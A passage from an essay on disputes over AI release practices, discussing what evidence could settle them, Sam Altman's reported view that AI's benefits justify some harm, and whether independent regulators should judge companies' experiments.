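Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Companies could publish how many serious faults outside testers found after employees, red-teamers and simulations had finished testing. Software maintainers could record how many of the flaws found during Glasswing had been repaired on most computers before attackers had comparable models. An outside auditor with access to several years of release decisions could probably determine whether lower standards spread from prototypes to official products.

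The effect on the race is harder to measure, because nobody can know how 2022 would have gone without ChatGPT. The disagreement about it is still over facts, but the people involved should be less confident than they usually sound.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman thinks AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), he said in the same interview that he would not limit access to AI even in return for a guarantee against large hacks, abuse and fraud, because he expects the benefits to be far greater. But he considers catastrophic risks unacceptable, and he rejects a future in which a single lab has the most powerful models and decides who may use them.

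Altman's estimate of the benefits is a factual claim, but someone could accept it and still object, because the people who get a useful assistant are usually not the people who lose their savings to fraud. How much harm to one group can be justified by benefits to another is a question of values. So is the choice Solaiman describes between concentrating power in a few companies and accepting more misuse.

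Critics have two different objections to companies judging their own experiments. Some expect an independent judge to make better decisions, which evidence could confirm or refute. They would consider a regulator a waste of money if it always reached the same conclusions as OpenAI. Others would still want that regulator because they believe the people at risk should have a say regardless.
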